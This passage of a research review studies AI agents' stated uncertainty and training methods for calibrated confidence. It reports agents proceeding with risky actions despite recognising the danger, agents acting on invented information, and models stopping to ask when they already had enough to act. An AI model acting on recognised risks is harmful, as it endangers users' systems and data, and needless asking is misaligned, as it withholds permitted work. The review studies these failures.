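In most of the flagged runs, the agent didn't notice anything wrong, so it had no doubt to ignore. But when GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did notice a problem, they went ahead almost half the time. The runs are few, and they mostly involve risks the agent recognised rather than controls it didn't understand. The o4-mini agent knew what 777 does, so its case differs from that of the biologist's agent, which doesn't know what the squares do.

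### Hedges that don't change the plan

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, studied agents that answer questions by searching a collection of Wikipedia pages. They changed only what the searches returned, which was either correct evidence, misleading evidence or nothing. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several pages, Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 out of 100 with correct evidence, 22.3 with none and 4.7 with persistently misleading evidence.

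The more Qwen2.5-7B hedged in its first step, the more likely it was to fail. An appendix reports the same trend for Llama-3.1-8B, which represents the other model family. The researchers conclude that an agent can sound doubtful while still following misleading evidence.

Misleading search results could cause both the hedging and the failure. The analysis seems to have pooled runs with good and bad results, and the researchers saw the agent express more uncertainty when the results were bad. If the bad results caused both, hedging was a sensible reaction, but the agent didn't change its actions. To find out whether hedging helps or harms, researchers would need to compare hedged and unhedged runs with the same search results.

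The same study suggests that doubt may not be enough when the model has nothing better to rely on. The researchers added a filter that ran each search twice and rejected the results if they disagreed. With half the search results corrupted, the filter blocked all the corrupted ones, but Qwen2.5-7B's score rose by only 3.6 points. Its success rate rose by 26.7 percentage points on the 60 questions it could answer without any evidence. On the other 240, it fell by 2.9 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Likewise, if the biologist's agent distrusts the squares but doesn't know another way to export the image, its doubt can prevent damage but can't complete the export.

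### Asking when there is no need

Agents can also make the opposite mistake and stop to ask when they already have enough information. Li, Lin and colleagues tested this in *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (October 2026) with text problems about scheduling meetings, choosing apartments, allocating objects and matching people. In one type, a group is choosing an apartment and one of its preferences is unknown. If the same apartment is best whatever that preference is, the model should choose it. If the best apartment depends on the missing preference, the model should ask. If no apartment meets the requirements, it should propose relaxing one of them.

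The 4,320 problems come in pairs. Both problems in a pair involve doubt about the same kind of information, but the model should ask or propose a change in only one of them and simply act in the other. GPT-6 Astra made 321 wrong decisions, 303 of them on problems where it should have acted. Claude Sonnet 5 made 551, including 468 on those problems. GPT-6 Astra was therefore wrong on about 14% of the problems where it should have acted and less than 1% of the others, while Claude Sonnet 5 was wrong on about 22% and 4%.

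Some of these errors came from unclear instructions. When the researchers specified exactly what each kind of response should contain on a subset of the problems, the share of pairs with both decisions right rose from 85.7% to 89.2% for GPT-6 Astra and from 74.1% to 81.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. When they also asked for supporting evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference, the shares rose to 95.2% and 88.7%. Writing out this evidence may help a model determine whether its doubt affects what it should do. If the biologist's agent isn't sure whether to save a TIFF or a PNG, but the program exports only TIFF files, the agent doesn't need to ask.

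These models had to handle uncertainty written into a problem, which is different from their own uncertainty about an icon. The prompts also listed asking as a possible response, while the agents in BLIND-ACT had no such action. This difference in options might partly explain why those agents rarely stop and these models stop too often. It can't be the full explanation, because models underused the option to abstain in RiskEval.

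### Four explanations

When an agent voices doubt and acts anyway, it may be exploring. Clicking the squares is a quick way to learn what they do, and if a save dialog opens, the agent can press Cancel. In that case the doubt is sincere, and the click is a sensible response to it. But an agent that is really exploring should check the result and revise its view if the result is unexpected.

Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Guessing Without Momentum*, looked for this behaviour in games whose rules the player has to discover. They studied one open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, in November 2026. In one game, the player has to alter a key until it matches the goal. The model stepped on a plus-shaped tile, which rotated the key, but it saw a flash and decided that it had collected the plus. It then walked to the goal, which opened. The goal would have opened under either explanation, so this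 was no evidence of what the tile did. The model realised its mistake later.

Human players turned the key again before entering the goal in 9 of 18 recordings, while the model did so in 1 of 4 comparable plays. The human players may have had other reasons for returning to the tile, and four plays is a very small sample. Still, the model's actions here look more like attempts to reach the goal than attempts to learn the rules.

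Two attempts to make the model check more did not improve its play. In the first, the researchers sampled 16 replies at each of five points where the model had misread or overlooked evidence. With general advice to check, 18 of the 80 replies chose the same next step as a successful play, compared with about 26 without the advice. When the researchers instead told the model the fact it had missed, 54 did. In the second attempt, fine-tuning made the model check its rules far more often, but it completed fewer new levels in the same time. As with the tooltip, a check is worth making only if its benefit justifies the time it takes.

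Alternatively, the hedge may be a habit. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that as few as 800 training examples can make a model start or stop expressing uncertainty in its reasoning. An agent with this habit might write "I'm not sure" about an icon that it identifies the same way every time. The hedge would then get a low faithfulness score, and the click would be unsurprising. But a habitual hedge can still affect behaviour. In the same paper, adding a brief expression of doubt rescued some failed lines of reasoning.

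The third explanation is that training rewards completed tasks. Suppose a model gets 1 point for finishing a task and 0 for making a mistake or stopping to ask. Then L and the threshold are both 0, and acting never scores lower than abstaining, however doubtful the model is. A model trained this way could learn to describe its uncertainty accurately without learning to stop.

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) suggests a related cause, that training on open-ended conversation encourages models to fill gaps with guesses. The researchers didn't compare models trained in different ways, so this is a conjecture. They froze agents' runs just before a likely error and asked various models for the next action. Some models tried to click buttons that weren't on the page. When the goal was impossible to reach, GPT-4o acted on invented information in 59% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet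 in 46%. The researchers put agents that stayed uncertain and kept exploring in a separate category, so these rates don't count all action under doubt as an error.

Finally, the agent may be deferring to the user. This fits the swap partition case, where Claude Sonnet 4 gave the request as its reason for continuing. It explains the click on the biologist's icon less well, because the biologist asked for an export and never mentioned the overlapping squares.

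### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers could separate the four explanations by returning to a step where the agent wrote "I'm not sure what the squares do" and clicked them anyway. They would first ask the agent ten or more times what the squares do. They would then repeat the step, this time having the program display a warning that changes to the image are permanent. In a separate test, they would repeat the original step but give the agent a way to ask questions and have the biologist add "ask me if you're unsure" to the request.

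| Explanation | Repeated answers about the icon | Mistakes become permanent | User says to ask if unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exploration** | Vary | Clicks much less | Asks if a question costs less than a trial click |
| **Habitual hedging** | Agree | Little change | May ask needlessly |
| **Training for completion** | Vary | Still clicks | Still clicks |
| **Deference to the request** | Vary | Still clicks | Asks |

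The answers should agree only if the hedging is habitual. If they vary, and the agent clicks much less often when warned that mistakes are permanent, that suggests it was exploring. An agent that keeps clicking despite the warning but asks when told to is probably deferring to the user. If it keeps clicking in both cases, its behavior is consistent with training to complete tasks, although it might also be bad at judging how serious a mistake would be, as RiskEval suggests. The agent's behavior after the original click is also evidence, because an exploring agent should check what changed and undo it if necessary.

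Existing results only hint at why agents act despite voiced doubt. In RiskEval, telling models to use their confidence hardly changed their decisions. Deference does not easily explain this result, which is consistent with a trained tendency to answer. In BLIND-ACT, the reflection prompt cut Claude Opus 4's rate by two thirds, so some agents respond strongly to instructions. However, that prompt also tells the agent to look for risks, and the agent may have behaved better because it noticed more of them.

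A search found no study of models released in 2026 that compares a computer-use agent's hedges with its next actions. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) provides 300 computer tasks that would suit such a study. Their instructions look harmless but can lead to harm. Its tests include Claude Opus 4.5 and EvoCUA-32B. Because EvoCUA-32B's weights are open, researchers could also edit its reasoning and measure its internal confidence at the steps where it hedged but went ahead.

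## Training agents to state their confidence and passing it on

Fine-tuning can make a model's stated confidence more informative, but what that confidence means depends on the training target. According to a survey by Lin and colleagues, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 in 2022 to add a probability to each answer, using its accuracy on similar questions as the target. Later projects have used as targets the position of a click, the outcome of a whole task, the model's agreement with itself, or another model's assessment of it.

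### Rewarding the click and the number

In *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured how inflated existing models' confidence was, then trained their own model, HyperClick. They started from Qwen2.5-VL and trained it on clicking tasks with a known box around each target control.

For each task, the model writes a click position and then a confidence c between 0 and 1. It earns

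R = R_format + R_correct + R_confidence.

R_format is 1 if the response follows the required layout, and R_correct is 1 if the click lands inside the box. The third reward compares the stated confidence with a target T:

R_confidence = 1 − (c − T)².

Inside the box, the target depends on the horizontal and vertical distances from the centre, dx and dy:

T = exp(−½ [(dx/σx)² + (dy/σy)²]).

Here σx is a quarter of the control's width and σy a quarter of its height. Outside the box, T is 0.

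Suppose the icon of overlapping squares is the right one and measures 40 × 40 pixels, so both σ values are 10. A click 10 pixels to the right of the centre has a target of exp(−½), or 0.61. Four possible responses would earn these rewards:

| Click | Stated confidence | Target | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Squares, 10 pixels off centre** | 0.61 | 0.61 | 3.00 |
| **Squares, 10 pixels off centre** | 0.90 | 0.61 | 2.91 |
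| **Gear** | 0.10 | 0 | 1.99 |
| **Gear** | 0.90 | 0 | 1.19 |

During training, the model produces eight responses to each task. Responses with above-average rewards become more likely, and the others become less likely. If these four were the whole group, the average reward would be 2.27, so training would discourage both clicks on the gear, but the confident one more strongly.

The correctness reward is essential. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model with only the confidence reward, its accuracy fell to 2.1% because it had learned to click in the wrong place and state a confidence of 0, which matches the target exactly.

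On ScreenSpot-Pro, the expected calibration error was 0.631 for the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.249 for HyperClick-7B. Accuracy rose from 26.8% to 48.2%, which reduces overconfidence even if stated confidence stays the same. If the untrained model was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average stated confidence was about 0.90. With HyperClick's accuracy, the same average would give an error of about 0.42, so more than half of the improvement could come from higher accuracy. The paper gives no AUROC for HyperClick, so it doesn't show how well the model's stated confidence separates correct clicks from incorrect ones.

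The confidence reward contributed little to the gain in accuracy. On ScreenSpot-V2, accuracy was 88.8% before training, 92.3% after training with the format and correctness rewards, and 93.7% after training with the confidence reward as well. The difference between the last two figures is about 18 of 1,272 tasks and could be due to chance.

### What the target teaches

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that HyperClick's confidence target isn't a probability of being right. A click just inside the middle of an icon's right edge works as well as one at its centre, but the target for the edge click is only about 0.14. An agent that always clicked at random points within the icon would be right every time, but its average target would be 0.36. If it learned to state its targets exactly, it would have a calibration error of 0.64. Zhang and colleagues also tried a target of 1 anywhere inside the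 icon's box, which would teach a true probability, but they report only the resulting accuracy (92.7%), not the calibration.

The target doesn't depend on the model's internal confidence either. If the agent clicks the gear in all ten runs and the gear is wrong, its sampled confidence in the gear is 1, but its target is 0. An agent that learned to state 0 in this case would be better calibrated but less faithful to its internal confidence. Because the training rewards using any information that predicts a wrong click, the agent would resemble a model with a built-in correctness probe.

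Zhang and colleagues also inserted click positions into HyperClick's output and had it generate a confidence number for each. The numbers were high around the target control and low elsewhere. HyperClick can therefore assess positions it didn't choose, rather than only report how strongly it preferred its own click. When it rated the same click eight times, the ratings had an average variance of 0.019, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.14.

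Training on outcomes can make an agent's stated confidence diverge from its internal confidence. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to state at each step the chance that the whole task would succeed. The agent worked in three text environments, ALFWorld (a simulated household), TextWorld (text games) and WebShop (an online shop). The reward had the same squared form as HyperClick's, with a target of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so stating the true probability of success maximizes the average reward.

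Before training on recorded runs, token entropy predicted success better than stated confidence did in all three environments. After training, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.850 on WebShop, up from 0.462, while token entropy had 0.430. The model had become more certain of its wording, especially on steps from runs that failed. Token entropy is only one measure of internal confidence, and Hathidara didn't check the statements against repeated answers. Still, the results show that an agent's stated confidence can become more accurate while agreeing less with one of its internal signals.

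Calibration error can also fall because an agent learns how rarely tasks succeed. When Hathidara trained the agent on its own live attempts in ALFWorld, the error fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, depending on the exact reward. Average stated confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, so an agent that stated 5.7% confidence at every step would have had almost no calibration error.

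The agent did learn more than that. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. The agent mostly improved at recognising which tasks it would fail. It didn't get measurably better at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same ALFWorld task, though it did in the early steps of TextWorld. An agent like this might warn the biologist that an export from this program will probably fail, but show no more doubt than usual at the step where it clicks the wrong icon.

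### Hedges matched to the model's own answers

Faithful uncertainty tuning trains a model to hedge its answers according to its internal confidence. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 factual questions from the PopQA dataset. For each answer, they estimated the model's confidence from the other nine and chose a matching hedge from a fixed scale. For example, confidence between 0.3 and 0.4 becomes "somewhat doubtful", and confidence between 0.55 and 0.7 becomes "likely". They used another language model to rewrite each answer to include its hedge, then trained the original model on the rewritten answers.

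The method needs no record of which answers are right. Suppose four of ten explanations of the overlapping squares are "export", three are "duplicate" and three are "merge". Each "export" answer agrees with three of the other nine, so the method rewrites it as "It is somewhat doubtful that this icon exports the image". Each "duplicate" or "merge" answer agrees with only two, so the method hedges it with "unlikely". All ten hedged answers go into the training data, so the model learns the hedges without learning to prefer one explanation.

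The researchers tested three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Tuning raised the models' faithfulness on PopQA, measured as cMFG, from 0.52–0.53 with an ordinary prompt to 0.71–0.79. For the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the gain carried over to two other question sets, where it scored 0.76 and 0.77. Its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points across the three sets.

OLMo 2 scored 0.78 on PopQA, but a constant hedge of "fifty-fifty" can score 0.75, so its score alone isn't convincing. The published frequencies of its hedges show that it used the whole scale, from "impossible" in 34% of its answers to "certain" in 2%. If it had used the hedges in these proportions regardless of its confidence, it would have scored about 0.63. Its hedges therefore track its sampled confidence to some extent.

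The wording could confuse a supervisor. When asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, the tuned model's top answer was "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director". This was its best guess, but it reads like a denial. An agent that writes "It is unlikely that this icon exports the image" and then clicks the icon would seem to be ignoring its own judgment, even though "export" may be its most common explanation of the icon.

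Eikema and colleagues tested their method only on question answering, and the general approach doesn't always work. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tried to train Gemma 3 4B to state as a percentage how much its sampled answers agreed. The preregistered version of the experiment failed, and only a version devised afterwards succeeded.

Even when it works, this kind of tuning teaches the model to sound confident about any mistake that it makes consistently.

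### Scores from an outside judge

OS-Kairos is a phone agent that scores each of its actions from 1 to 5 and asks for help when the score is low. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) call this score the agent's confidence, but it comes from GPT-4o.

Cheng and colleagues collected the scores by having an existing agent, OS-Atlas-Pro-7B, attempt tasks on real phones. At each step, GPT-4o proposed its own action and then scored the agent's action, given the screenshot, the plan and both proposals. If the score was below 5, the system carried out GPT-4o's action instead. They then fine-tuned the agent to output an action followed by a score.

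The score therefore predicts GPT-4o's opinion. No step measures the agent's token probabilities, hidden states or agreement among samples. If GPT-4o also believes that the overlapping squares export the image, a click on them gets a 5, however much the agent's own explanations vary. Cheng and colleagues also trained other models, including the much smaller Qwen2-VL-2B, on the scores given to OS-Atlas-Pro-7B's actions. Those scores can't have measured the smaller model's confidence, because that model hadn't taken the actions.

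The choice of judge also matters. The trained agent matched the judge on whether a step needed help 86.87% of the time with GPT-4o's scores, but 57.63% of the time with Qwen-VL-MAX's.

A prediction of an outside opinion can still be useful. On the researchers' own test set, OS-Kairos completed 88.20% of tasks, compared with 55.90% for OS-Atlas-Pro-7B after ordinary fine-tuning. But the researchers filled in the correct action whenever OS-Kairos asked for help, so an agent that asked at every step would complete every task. In more informative live tests on 50 instructions, OS-Atlas-Pro-7B completed 26% alone, while OS-Kairos completed 32% with GPT-4o answering its requests and 70% with a person answering them. The helper's ability clearly mattered a great deal, and GPT-4o completed only 36% when it did the tasks itself.

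### Doubt lost between planner and actor

Some agents divide the work between a planner, which decides what to click, and an actor, which finds it on the screen. Suppose the planner gives the overlapping squares icon a 36% chance of being the best choice, the File menu 34% and the gear icon 30%. It sends the actor the instruction "click the overlapping squares", which is the same instruction it would have sent if it had been 95% sure.

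*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (June 2026) states this formally. If two internal states π₁ and π₂ produce the same message y, any estimate g(y) based on the message alone is the same for both. The actor in this example also sees the screenshot, so it may form its own estimate of uncertainty about the icon, but it can't recover the planner's uncertainty.

The paper compares four ways of passing on uncertainty. Qwen-1.5B answered questions using a web search. The researchers sampled 20 answers per question and labelled the model's uncertainty as high or low by how much the answers varied. They then tested how well they could predict the label from what the first component passed on.

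| Passed on | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer only** | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| **Answer and a confidence score** | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| **Answer and a text note about the doubt** | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| **Answer and a signal from the hidden states** | 0.874 | 89.3% |

Elsewhere, the paper classifies 79% of the questions as highly uncertain. If the accuracy column uses the same labels, always predicting high uncertainty would have been about as accurate as using the text note.

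The paper argues that doubt needs a "latent carrier", meaning a signal made from hidden states. The experiment suggests that this particular confidence score was poor, but it doesn't show that a single number can't convey the doubt. A probe can compress the hidden-state signal into one number, and passing on that number would give the same AUROC of 0.874. A richer signal might help the actor if it identified what the planner was unsure about, but the experiment didn't test this, or whether a second agent would make better decisions with any of these signals.

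*Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested decisions made using another agent's confidence. In its system, MASCAL, one copy of Qwen3-8B answers part of a question and passes its answer, evidence and confidence to a second copy, which can search further before giving the final answer. To produce the confidence, the model writes an assessment of its answer, and the system then takes the probability of the token H over the token L. Training brings this probability closer to the answer's actual chance of being right and gives the second copy practice in using it.

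The system answered 59.0% of questions correctly when the second agent saw the first agent's confidence score. Hiding the score cut this to 50.0%, and replacing it with a random number cut it to 49.3%. Part of the drop may have occurred because the second agent relied on a score it always had in training. But a system trained without any score reached only 47.5%, so confidence training did seem to help. The second agent also searched more when the first was less confident.

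A bad confidence score can be worse than no score. When the second agent reviewed answers to maths problems, accuracy was 78.7% with the real score, 77.4% with no score and 73.1% with a random one. Fan and colleagues also cite an experiment without the calibration loss as evidence that uncalibrated scores are misleading. But they removed that loss from the second agent's training, so the score it received should have been as well calibrated as before.

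Written confidence worked less well in this system. When the agents wrote their confidence as text, accuracy was 50.0%, about the same as when the score was hidden. A planner that passes on a token probability may therefore help an actor more than one that writes "I'm 40% sure", if the developer can access the probability.

### What each repair needs and changes

All the methods in the table require training the model, which outsiders can do with open weights but usually not with a closed model.

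| Method | Labels for training | Samples during training | Needed in use | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HyperClick** | A box around each target control | 8 per task | Written output | Statement and click |
| **Hathidara's outcome training** | Success or failure of each task | 6 attempts per task in live training | Written output | Mainly the statement |
| **Faithful uncertainty tuning** | None | 10 answers per question | Written output | Statement |
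| **OS-Kairos** | GPT-4o's scores and corrected actions | None beyond the recorded runs | Written output and a helper | Statement and action |
| **MASCAL** | Whether each answer is right | 8 per question for the second agent | Probabilities of two tokens | Confidence score and the next agent's actions |

Another option is to correct the model's stated confidence while it runs. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reads an estimate of accuracy from the hidden states and steers the stated confidence to match it. Steering lowered calibration error in every model tested. The method leaves the answer unchanged but needs access to the hidden states on every run.

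In *Learning from Reliable Negatives*, Liu and colleagues teach a model where to click but not to express doubt. Their method samples several clicks, treats the one with the most confident coordinates as correct, and rewards the model for clicking near it. This requires no labelled controls, but it can reinforce a confident mistake. If the model is most confident about the gear when the gear is wrong, it will learn to click the gear more often.

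A faithful hedge would show the biologist that the agent's explanations of the icon vary, and a confidence score trained on outcomes might reveal a misreading that the agent makes every time. An agent could report both. If it explained the squares the same way in nine of ten samples but gave the click only a 20% chance of success, it might be misreading the icon consistently, or it might have trouble hitting small icons. Checking the icon's tooltip would help distinguish these two problems.
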